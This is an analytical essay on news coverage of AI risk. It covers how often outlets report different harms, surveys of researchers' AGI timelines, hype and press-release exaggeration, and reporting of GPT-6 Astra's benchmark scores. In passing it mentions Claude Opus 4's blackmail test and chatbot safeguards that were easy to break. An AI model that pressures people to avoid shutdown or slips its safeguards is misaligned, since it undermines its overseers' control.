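These numbers are approximate. Two of the authors coded 1,060 harms by hand with almost perfect agreement (an alpha of 0.97), but GPT-4o's labels matched theirs poorly, with an average F1 of 0.60 across all categories. The authors reported only the six categories in which GPT-4o found at least 70 percent of the harms that the human coders had placed there. In a few of these six, more than a third of the harms it included belonged elsewhere, according to the human coders. The authors argue that many of the mismatches were defensible alternatives and that only 14.6 percent of the model's labels were plainly wrong. They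 could also retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they had selected. Paywalls blocked many of the others, so the results lean towards news that people can read for free.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same three researchers, compared six countries over the same period. It used different categories, on which GPT-4o did much better, with an average F1 of 0.90. The four columns below show the share of each country's articles that reported a given risk.

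| Country | Socioeconomic and environmental | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxicity | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% | 18.9% |
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% | 19.5% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% | 18.4% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% | 21.9% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% | 16.4% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% | 15.4% |

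The paper suggests that the history of apartheid may explain why discrimination ranks higher in South Africa, and that conflict in the Middle East may explain why it ranks higher in Israel. This is a guess, and the differences could also come from the mix of outlets without paywalls in each country.

The study sorted 69 American outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Discrimination and toxicity appeared in 36.1 percent of articles from right-wing outlets and 24.9 percent of those from left-wing outlets, but this single category covered nearly opposite problems. Right-wing outlets complained that Google's Gemini had depicted America's founders as people of colour and that chatbots were biased against conservatives. Left-wing outlets reported on algorithms that turned down mortgage applicants of colour, and on the wrongful arrest of a pregnant woman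 after a facial recognition error. The right-wing figure is also based on few articles, since right-wing outlets supplied under 6 percent of the American sample.

In the 27-country study by Allaham and colleagues, existential risk appeared in 9.1 percent of right-wing outlets' articles on AI harms and 6.8 percent of left-wing outlets'. In the study's American articles on safety problems, left-wing outlets tended to report that a chatbot's safeguards were easy to break, while right-wing outlets wrote about catastrophe and loss of control.

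The six-country study puts both of those subjects in a single category, "AI system safety, failures and limitations", and 20 percent of the American articles fell into it. Someone could cite the 7.2 percent from the same team's other study as evidence that the press neglects AI safety, or this 20 percent as evidence that it does not.

In *“AI” discourse as misinformation*, Kaiser charted how often American media used "AI", "generative AI" and "AGI" between November 2020 and November 2023. Journalists typically wrote just "AI", which Kaiser thinks leads readers to imagine science-fiction machines when the article is about a chatbot. The frequency of the term "AGI" is a poor guide to interest in the idea, because some articles use "superintelligence" or "human-level AI" instead, and an article that ridicules AGI counts as much as one that takes it seriously.

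### How the complaints hold up

GPT-4o identified a negative impact in about 38 percent of the articles in the 27-country sample, and most of those articles were about issues such as jobs, privacy and elections. In Spain, *Artificial intelligence in the public debate* examined 2,705 texts that six newspapers published in the year after ChatGPT appeared, and found 878 statements about specific risks, or roughly one for every three texts. These findings contradict the complaint of "relentlessly negative coverage obsessed with 'killer robots'" that Nielsen says many technologists make in private.

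Reports of things going wrong aren't a growing share of AI news either. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that groups news articles into events and picks out those in which AI caused harm or could have done. Such incidents are receiving more coverage, but the OECD says on the monitor's website that they have fallen as a share of all AI news. A talk on the same data, *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), describes the share as stable. The monitor can't show whether more incidents are happening or reporters are noticing more of them.

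Averages across articles don't reflect prominence. A magazine cover story about extinction counts the same as a short item about a new photo app. The cover is more prominent, so a technologist has reason to remember it even if it isn't typical of AI news.

These studies partly support Filan's complaint that the press neglects catastrophic risk from AGI. Existential risk was a minor subject in 2022–2024, even among articles about harm. Whether it got too little space depends on how likely a catastrophe is, and counting articles can't settle that. The press was already covering the subject years before ChatGPT. For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Fast and Horvitz paid workers to rate mentions of AI in 30 years of New York Times articles. They found growing worry about losing control of AI, along with growing hope for its use in healthcare.

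The same percentages count against Kapoor and Narayanan's opposite complaint, that talk of extinction crowds out present problems. Discrimination alone appeared in 13 percent of the articles on harms, nearly twice the figure for existential risk. But the percentages can't show what editors would have published without the extinction stories.

These findings may already be out of date, because even studies published in 2026 mostly describe older news. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) combined software analysis of millions of newspaper articles and social media posts with interviews of 57 AI professionals. They identify whether to slow down or speed up AI development as one of the main debates about AI, but their data end in 2024. *Perceptions of AI* (2026), by the commercial media-monitoring company CARMA, covers 6,006 articles from the first half of 2026,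 but its sample ends just before the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation.

Counts of sources, topics and tone don't test several of the researchers' complaints, such as that articles get numbers wrong, omit the conditions of a test or attribute feelings to software. Headlines have had more study, partly because there has been so much AI news since ChatGPT. Vicsek and colleagues note that, as a result, most analyses cover only headlines or parts of articles. Nielsen cites early work that found British headlines swinging between promises to solve society's problems and warnings of imminent danger. A study of headlines alone would give a misleading picture of the coverage of Claude Opus 4's blackmail test, because the articles were more careful than the headlines.

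Toney (2021), in *A Large-Scale, Automated Study of Language Surrounding Artificial Intelligence*, measured which words appeared near "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" in news articles and in scientific publications from 2011 to 2019, and how those associations changed. This method can show that reporters and scientists use different vocabularies or take an interest in different applications, but not that an article misreported a paper, because it doesn't match articles with the research behind them.

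To measure accuracy, coders would have to compare each article with the paper it covers and any press release, checking the same points in each, such as what the researchers tested, under what conditions and how strongly they stated the conclusion. They would need to understand the papers, so this would be much slower than recording who was quoted. The press release would show whether an error began with the reporter or with the company's publicity, as the story about Facebook chatbots inventing a language did.

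## How far journalists and researchers disagree about transformative AI

Hashim told Filan that people in the AI industry regard AI that can do nearly everything a human can as "possible and imminent", and that most journalists "just don't buy it". He added that many journalists see predictions of when it will arrive as marketing. These remarks combine several disagreements. A journalist might doubt that such AI is possible, that it will come soon, or that the people predicting it believe what they say. Another might accept all three points but think other news matters more.

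Someone can be sceptical on one of these questions and not on the rest. In the Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2025), the technology critic Max Read described some journalists who doubt that AI can do what its makers claim, and others who find it impressive but doubt that anyone will make money from it. The second group does not disagree with researchers about what AI can do. The illustrators and writers Read mentioned who oppose AI because it threatens their living do not necessarily disagree either, since their objection assumes that AI works well enough to replace them.

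### Whether it is possible

Few researchers say that AGI is impossible. The publication Cybernews polled 103 of them between October 1 and 9, 2026, and four (3.9 percent) thought nobody could build it, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Another 22.3 percent said it already existed. The poll defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, which is an easier standard than Hashim's.

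The respondents were less confident about how to reach AGI. While 52.4 percent said it needs a fundamental breakthrough, 66 percent said it already existed or would arrive within five years. The shares total more than 100 percent, so at least 18 percent of respondents gave both answers. Either they expect the breakthrough soon or they didn't reconcile their answers. The percentages are rough because the survey had only 103 respondents.

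Hashim thought most journalists were very sceptical that transformative AI is possible at all. Read, by contrast, says that "AGI" has no agreed and measurable meaning, so he sees no clear answer to whether it is possible.

### When researchers expect it

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It ran the latest round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The group emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10 percent, and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake.

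The main question was when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. A separate question was when machines could take over every occupation. The table gives the year by which respondents, taken together, saw a 50 percent chance of each.

| Survey round | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 |
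| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

In 2016 the date for every task was 2061. It moved two years earlier over the next six years, then 17 years earlier over the two after that. The later dates in the right-hand column are hard to reconcile with these. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. AI Impacts doesn't know why the dates for occupations are so much later, though the two questions differ in wording and definition. A reporter citing the same survey could truthfully give either 2042 or 2098 as the date by which researchers see even odds of full automation.

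For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), which had 2,778 respondents, AI Impacts asked some people for the year at which a given probability would be reached and others for the probability by a given year. It then combined the answers into one curve, so the survey's 50 percent dates are not years that half the researchers named. The curve was wide, with a 10 percent chance of machines doing every task by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends giving two points on the curve instead of the middle one. Its summary, which pools tasks and occupations, gives a 20 percent chance by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103.

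Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes critics of the earlier rounds, who objected to the low number of respondents and to the group's ties to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good and often prioritizes risks from AI. Katja Grace of AI Impacts replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the case against expecting AI to cause extinction, and that her colleagues' views vary more than people think. Her reply addresses the charge of bias better than the objection about the number of respondents. If nine in ten people don't reply, those who do may be unusually interested in the subject.

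The survey probably also has too few of the people Hashim was describing. AI Impacts thinks the survey under-represents researchers at frontier companies, because those companies publish less and less at the conferences where it got its contact addresses.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute published more recent figures in June 2026, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Its "experts" are a standing panel of people from industry, policy researchers and economists, as well as AI scientists. The institute also surveys members of the public and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about geopolitics. This round ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026.

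The institute set a demanding standard for AGI. In every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the job's useful non-physical tasks, and it must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. A footnote describes the standard differently, as beating the top human performance on the vast majority of such tasks. Panelists then forecast whether more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists and, if so, in what year.

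The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that this would happen before 2100. If it does, the median year was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80 percent, with a median year of 2047. The institute's own heading reports "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", which drops the condition. Put back, the condition changes the answer:

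chance of AGI by 2050 ≈ 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

The same calculation puts the panel's estimated probability of AGI at about 20 percent by 2039 and 60 percent by 2065, so it passes 50 percent only in the late 2050s.

These figures are rough, because the product of two medians isn't always the median of the products. Suppose three experts put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 100, 80 and 30 percent, and the chance that it comes by 2050, if it comes at all, at 10, 90 and 50 percent. The medians are 80 and 50 percent, which multiply to 40 percent. But multiplying each expert's own two answers gives 10, 72 and 15 percent, and the median of those is 15. The error disappears if the experts who are surest of AGI also expect it soonest.

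The institute also asked about AI's effects on society, which is closer to the original meaning of transformative AI. It used a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which electricity ranks at level 8, agriculture at level 9, and events like the rise of humans at level 10. On average, experts gave a 35 percent chance that AI would reach level 9 or 10 by 2040, well above the roughly 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039 that their other answers imply. The comparison is loose because the first figure is an average and the second comes from medians. The answers needn't conflict, since AI could change the world as much as farming did and still fail the institute's test in a few professions.

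### Company leaders and other forecasters

The heads of AI companies have given much earlier dates. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, 80,000 Hours' comparison of forecasts by group, put their view in January 2025 at a 25 percent chance of AGI by 2026. It says they have the best view of the next generation of systems but that their definition of AGI is unclear. In Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, the phrase "in sight" comes from Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, hinted that the model might begin the era of AGI, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article.

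Brockman's date and the median panelist's are therefore decades apart. Part of the gap comes from differing definitions, since few people would claim that Astra outperforms nine in ten professionals in every desk job. Incentives also matter, because a company raising money benefits from giving an early date and a panelist does not.

But the panel may be too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* warned that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. For example, when the survey behind the June figures opened, the best model METR had tested could complete software tasks that take a skilled person an hour and a half, with an 80 percent success rate. The median expert predicted that this would rise to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On May 8, before the survey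 had closed, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results at 3.1 hours.

Other groups expect AGI earlier than the panel does. National security experts surveyed for the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* had a median best guess of 2032 and were 90 percent confident of AGI by 2040. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, titled its November 2026 update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", according to the references in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026). An intelligence explosion is a rapid series of improvements in which AI systems build better AI systems.

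Survey results therefore differ on whether AI researchers think AGI is imminent. In the Cybernews poll, two thirds said that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, but the poll was small, took place in October 2026 and used an easier standard than Hashim's. AI Impacts' survey had about 15 times as many respondents, used a standard closer to his and took place soon after he spoke. Its respondents gave even odds of reaching that standard only by 2042. On that evidence, his description fitted the company leaders better than the field as a whole.

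### The end of 2025

In the same interview, Hashim said people at the workshop were discussing the possibility of having such AI "by the end of next year" (2025). He didn't think this was likely, but he called the chance "non-negligible".

No AI system could do nearly everything a human can at the end of 2025, and the hour-and-a-half limit on software tasks dates from April 2026. Many forecasters had become less hopeful, or less fearful, by the end of 2025. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* tracks individual forecasters and shows that only one, Benjamin Todd, moved his date for AGI earlier during 2025. Everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

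A journalist who heard the workshop's talk and dismissed it was right about 2025, but that is weak evidence of better judgement. Suppose a researcher gave AGI by 2025 a 10 percent chance and a sceptical reporter gave it 1 percent. The researcher then gave a 90 percent chance that it wouldn't arrive and the reporter 99 percent, so its absence favours the reporter by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1. It would count heavily against someone who had called AGI by 2025 probable. Small chances also add up over repeated forecasts, so a researcher who gives 10 percent every year for 20 years without AGI arriving should expect to lose his audience.

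It is too early to judge some of the predictions. The columnist Ezra Klein wrote in March 2025 that his sources in AI laboratories and government expected AGI within two to three years, so no one can say before 2028 that they were wrong.

### Whether they mean it

The evidence that researchers are sincere has grown since Hashim spoke. When Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic on making AI systems act on human values, said he believed it too and put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10 percent. Coxon also denied that this was a marketing stunt. In the post that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces, he wrote that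 many executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press "to sound sensible". If so, reporters who discount what these people say in interviews will underestimate how worried they are.

According to SmartMania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Mary Phuong, a researcher at Google DeepMind, invites people to be suspicious of what she says because an AI company pays her. She was one of 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic interviewed by the nonprofit Palisade Research. Palisade found them through its own contacts and acknowledges that they aren't representative.

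AI Impacts' survey is better evidence on this point because few of its respondents worked at frontier companies and had a product to promote. Their median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was still 10 percent, up from 5 percent a year earlier. The belief is too common among people who don't profit from it to be only a sales pitch.

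Sincere people can be wrong, and many cryptocurrency enthusiasts also meant what they said. Read would like someone who expects AI to transform the world to explain why the promises about cryptocurrency failed and why the promises about AI deserve more trust.

### How much it matters beside other news

Read mainly doubts AI's historical importance. He accepts that AI is advancing and that business and politics are absorbing it, but he finds it hard to believe that in 50 or 100 years people will see AI as the biggest event of a period that also included a new cold war, the killing in Gaza and what he called "the dismantling of the American state".

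This argument depends more on timing than it appears to. Read chose to look back from fifty years after his interview, which is 2075. The Forecasting Research Institute's figures imply a chance above 60 percent that a system better than most professionals at nearly every desk job will exist by then. Someone who accepted that forecast would struggle to rank AI below most of Read's other stories from 2075. An editor planning next week's pages can reasonably look much less far ahead, and she would then put a war first whatever she believes about AI in 2050.

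Researchers don't all rank the most extreme outcomes first either. Portfolio describes a study of more than 4,000 researchers in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open question. In AI Impacts' survey, 83 percent said that AI making false information easier to spread warranted substantial or extreme concern, and 43 percent said the same about AI causing a catastrophe. People can believe there is a 10 percent chance of disaster and still worry more, day to day, about something more likely.

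### What journalists believe

No one seems to have surveyed journalists on whether or when they expect transformative AI. Other surveys cover how they use AI and what worries them about its effect on their work, but neither shows what they think about AGI. The public relations software company Muck Rack (2026) analysed responses from 897 journalists, mostly in the United States, and found that 82 percent use AI tools and 26 percent count unchecked AI among the industry's top concerns. The media company Cision surveyed nearly 1,900 journalists in 19 markets, and 43 percent named the rise of AI in journalism as one of their biggest challenges (Abramo, 2026, *Journalists using AI to save time but don't want AI-generated pitches*). The Reuters Institute's *AI adoption by UK journalists and their newsrooms* covers the habits and attitudes of 1,004 journalists in Britain.

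The public's views can't stand in for journalists' views, because nobody has shown that reporters think like the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's public sample expects AI to handle eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2037, seven years later than its experts do.

The claim that journalists and researchers are far apart therefore rests on personal accounts, and the people giving them disagree. Hashim talks to both groups as part of his job, but he was at an alignment workshop when he described researchers. As a comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* points out, people who think AGI is far off are less likely to go into AI safety.

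"I don't think journalists have been underestimating AI," Read said, and he saw no uniform reaction among them. He thought the best-known technology columnists at the biggest American papers were plainly not sceptics, and that The New York Times had done much to drive the excitement of early 2025. Klein, his colleague Kevin Roose, Casey Newton and The New Yorker's Joshua Rothman had all urged readers to take AGI or AI's growing abilities seriously. Roose thought most people were underestimating AI, but Read suspected he got his impression of the sceptics partly from hostile replies on social media.

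Both accounts could be accurate. Read's examples are mostly columnists, and a paper can employ two who expect AGI within three years while its reporters on energy, schools and elections never think about it. Hashim's complaint is about those reporters, a much larger group that nobody has counted.

### Profiles of believers

The sympathetic magazine profiles that Filan mentioned to Hashim were of people such as Grace, the blogger Scott Alexander and Jaime Sevilla, who studies trends in AI. The writers accepted that their subjects were sincere and basically rational, yet their subjects' beliefs seemed to have no effect on the rest of the coverage. Hashim attributed this to journalists treating the beliefs as "kooky interesting ideas", as they would any other odd conviction. Filan compared the profiles to those of Christian dispensationalists, who believe that history is moving through a series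 of divinely appointed ages towards the second coming. Reporters can write about dispensationalists with sympathy, but they don't ask which presidential candidate would bring the second coming sooner.

Sympathetic profiles are poor evidence of what journalists think, because a reporter can write a fair profile just by describing what someone else believes. A reporter who asks how a budget or a pension system would cope with AGI has to treat it as something that might happen, and Hashim thought most journalists did not yet treat it that way.

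By September 2026 some outlets had begun to assess the belief itself. The Los Angeles Times put Hubinger's 10 percent in a headline as a question, and the Bloomberg article concluded that AI probably wouldn't kill everyone, though the odds were worryingly high. These articles were still about AI, whereas Hashim's test would be whether a reporter who had read the same surveys thought to mention them in a story about something else, such as a 30-year mortgage or an accounting degree.

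## Hype, and the argument that talk of AGI is marketing

Hashim thought many journalists take predictions of AGI to be marketing. They have some reason to, since AI companies do exaggerate and reporters repeat the exaggerations. But an enormous claim is not necessarily exaggerated, even when the person making it profits from it.

Hype is a claim about a technology that goes beyond the evidence, made or repeated in a way that draws attention or money. Some scholars use the word more broadly, including one writing for 4S, an academic society for social studies of science, who also counts "collective frenzy" and strong emotion. The narrower meaning suits reporters better because they can compare a claim with the evidence for it.

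Accurately reporting a large claim isn't hype. On September 3, 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing on GPT-6 Astra by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reported that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI and that he left users to decide whether Astra qualified. That article is accurate even if Brockman is wrong. VentureBeat's *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) attributed a stronger claim to the company itself, that Astra likely marks the onset of AGI. Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) noted the same day that OpenAI wasn't officially making that claim. Fried's and Franzen's headlines both used Brockman's line, so even Fried's careful article gave it the prominence he presumably wanted.

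A forecast can also fail without having been hype. Someone who gives AGI a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2027, and explains why, hasn't hyped it if it doesn't arrive by then. Calling it nearly certain on the same evidence would have been hype, even if AGI did arrive in time.

Critics can spread hype too. Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's inflated claims about its product and reverses only the value judgement (Vinsel 2021, *You're Doing It Wrong*). Belshaw, in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, connects the idea to Meta, which benefits when investors believe that it is extraordinarily good at getting people to buy things. A critic who warns that Meta can control minds repeats that sales pitch, even though the critic means it as an accusation.

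Vice applied the term "criti-hype" to warnings that AGI will fire the world's nuclear weapons or turn everyone into paperclips. Such a warning is criti-hype only if it rests on an inflated claim, so a reporter who uses the label still has to find out what AI can do. Pixel Envy's *A Guide For Tech Journalism* quotes the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who tells reporters to distrust overconfident critics and "techies" alike and to set evidence beside what either group says.

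### How exaggeration gets into the news

The best evidence on where exaggeration begins comes from health research. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014), published in the medical journal BMJ, examined 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011. It compared each release with the journal paper behind it and with any news stories about the work, 668 in all.

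The researchers treated the research paper as the baseline and looked for statements that went beyond it: advice to readers, causal claims based only on a correlation, or conclusions about people drawn from work on animals, cells or simulations. They rated how strongly a statement implied cause on a seven-point scale, which ranks "drinking wine might increase cancer risk" above a statement that the two are associated and below "drinking wine increases cancer risk". When a newspaper made a stronger claim than the research paper, they checked whether the press release had already made it.

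| Kind of exaggeration | Share of press releases that exaggerated | News stories that exaggerated after such a release | News stories that exaggerated after other releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Relevance to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

The odds that a news story exaggerated a causal claim were about 4.3 to 1 when the press release had exaggerated it and 0.22 to 1 when it had not, a roughly 20-fold difference. The study's figures also imply that about seven in ten of the stories that exaggerated a causal claim followed a release that had already done so, while reporters added the exaggeration themselves in the rest.

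The study can't show that the releases caused the exaggeration, because reporters may be tempted to overstate the same findings that press officers do. But researchers who blame the press for such errors should look at their own universities first. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) points out that scientists approve these releases.

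Exaggeration may not have made coverage more likely. Newspapers covered 57 percent of the press releases that exaggerated a causal claim and 50 percent of those that didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But a Dutch team later found that exaggerated releases were 1.5 times as likely to make the news, so the evidence is mixed.

Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, repeated the study with releases from 2014 and 2015. Their result for causal claims was almost the same, with exaggeration in 82 percent of stories that followed an exaggerated release and 16 percent of those that followed other releases. The result for animal research was also similar, but the pattern for advice disappeared. They suspect this was because of their coding rule, which would count a press officer's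 sensible warning not to eat too much chocolate as exaggeration if the paper hadn't included it.

Press offices may be able to improve. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* reports that the share of releases with overstated causal claims fell from 28 percent in 2014 to 13 percent in 2015, after the BMJ paper drew wide publicity. The fall could also be natural variation.

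These percentages can't be assumed to hold for AI. The BMJ team could measure exaggeration because every press release had a peer-reviewed paper behind it. An AI company often publishes its evidence and its publicity in the same blog post, so reporters have nothing separate to check the claims against. The launch of Astra was an exception, because the organisation that runs one of the tests published its own results the same day.

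### Astra's two scores

ARC-AGI-3, a test run by the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, is a collection of simple video games without instructions. An AI system has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning, and it scores well only if it finishes in few moves by human standards.

To play, a model needs a harness, the software that connects it to the task. The harness shows the model each screen, carries out its moves, and determines which tools it has and what information it retains between moves. ARC Prize's Standard harness discards the model's private reasoning after every move and keeps only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the reasoning and replaces the record with a summary when it gets too long.

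ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score was 62.7 percent with the Standard harness and 99.9 percent with the adapter. Memory mattered more than extra thinking, since Astra still scored 96.7 percent with the adapter when its reasoning effort was set to "none".

Astra's 62.7 percent is the score to compare with those of other models, because ARC Prize tests them all with the same Standard harness. With that harness, OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8 percent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent. The still earlier GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Astra's result was a very large advance over all three.

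OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, instead says the model "saturates" the test at 99.9 percent. Its table lists that score beside Sol's 7.8 and Opus 5's 30.2. A footnote discloses that Astra ran with OpenAI's own harness, "which changes two settings to better match real-world performance", but doesn't give the 62.7 percent. A reader who skips the footnote will think Astra beat Sol by 92 points on the same test.

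OpenAI has a reasonable case for its harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published five weeks before the launch, explains that Sol had to work out each game again after every move and eventually lost track of its earliest moves. Changing both settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. Customers use the model with those settings on. The Decoder reported ARC Prize's reply that a standardised approach keeps comparisons fair. Comparing models requires ARC Prize's number, though someone choosing a product may prefer OpenAI's.

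ARC Prize called Astra "meaningful progress" but wrote, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". When ARC Prize released its test, it said that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much of life lacks.

### How the press reported the scores

Some outlets got this right within hours. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, put the comparable figure first in his headline. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison gave both figures. In Japan, ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* said in its headline that Astra had surpassed humans at tackling the unknown, but the article gave the 62.7 percent and said that OpenAI had not achieved AGI. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* advised adding a caveat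 whenever the 99.9 percent is quoted.

In its launch coverage, the technology site TNW compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent without mentioning the harness. In a follow-up, *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*, it told readers that Astra had reached human parity. TNW later admitted both omissions in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. That headline overstates the harness's effect, since Sol reached only 38.3 percent with the same two settings, though on a different set of games. But TNW also reports that a harness from Nvidia took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2 percent to clearing every level, so Astra's 99.9 percent doesn't show that it is the better model.

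Sceptical coverage also exaggerated. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* said that independent researchers and benchmark creators blamed Astra's record scores on "heavy prompt optimization", but ARC Prize's post attributes the gap to memory settings and doesn't mention prompts. Live Science also called a price rise from $4 to $10 a 250 percent increase, when it is 150 percent. It presented the testing firm Artificial Analysis as contradicting OpenAI's results because Astra scored no higher than Sol on the firm's index. OpenAI's launch table includes that index and shows Astra at 61.2, Sol at 60.9 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 ahead of both.

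Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the launch post and found that several numbers had changed. Astra's hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, went from 4.2 percent to 2 percent and back. The ARC-AGI-3 score went from 98.6 percent, in the draft OpenAI sent reporters under embargo, to 99.9 percent. In ARC Prize's table, 98.6 is the adapter score at maximum reasoning effort, while 99.9 comes from a lower setting. OpenAI says in the post that it reports the best score at any effort, so the company probably just switched to the higher score.

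Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini about "benchmaxxing", in which companies rerun tests under different conditions to get the highest score. Vincent Sunn Chen, who works on AI evaluation at Snorkel AI, told her that scores often change in the last hours before a launch. Some of the changes favoured Anthropic's models, which is evidence against simple manipulation. But choosing the best of several runs raises a score even when every run is done honestly, and readers rarely learn how many runs there were.

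### Read's argument

Brockman's remark is the kind of talk that Max Read had warned journalists about in April 2025. In his interview with CJR, the Columbia Journalism Review, Read was answering several prominent columnists who had urged readers to take AGI seriously. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AGI has no widely accepted definition that would let anyone measure whether it has arrived.
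2. AI companies gain when people believe that AGI is close.
3. Journalists who adopt the term therefore serve the industry.

Read says a journalist can drop "AGI" and still write that the technology works, is powerful and may make money. The cruder view, that predictions of AGI are marketing and therefore false, needs premises that he doesn't supply.

Several people have tried to make AGI measurable. ARC Prize defines it as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and Hendrycks and colleagues gave models a percentage score. Neither definition is generally accepted, so Read's first premise still holds. But it proves less than he wants, because a word can be useful without a sharp threshold. He suggests comparing AI to the printing press or the internet, neither of which transformed society on a particular day.

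His better point is that people talk about AGI as a single moment, like Frankenstein throwing the switch. Brockman said he believed the moment had come and then let users decide whether Astra qualified, so no evidence could show he was wrong. A reporter could have asked him to defend the definition in OpenAI's charter, which requires a system to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Astra's 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, a test of multistep office workflows, would then have been worth discussing.

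The companies do gain from belief in AGI. Read mentions fundraising and a clause in OpenAI's deal with Microsoft, as it stood in April 2025, that let OpenAI end the relationship once its board declared AGI. Fundraising is the better example, because the clause depended on the board and not on what newspapers wrote. TNW noted that Brockman spoke as OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, when such a declaration is valuable, but added that he "may well be right".

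However, AI Impacts' surveys show that many researchers outside frontier companies also take the prospect of AGI seriously. Academics benefit from excitement about their field too, through grants and students, and some have industry ties. But their stake is much smaller than Brockman's, and it doesn't explain why so many of them say there is a substantial chance of human extinction, since saying so is unlikely to attract students.

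Read's conclusion also rests on the unstated premise that using the term "AGI" makes readers more likely to believe AGI is near. Whether it does depends on the article. Business Standard used "AGI" throughout a piece that explained why Astra's score didn't establish that AGI had been achieved. Accurate news can also help a company. A rise from 7.8 to 62.7 percent is excellent publicity for OpenAI, but leaving it out for that reason would mislead readers.

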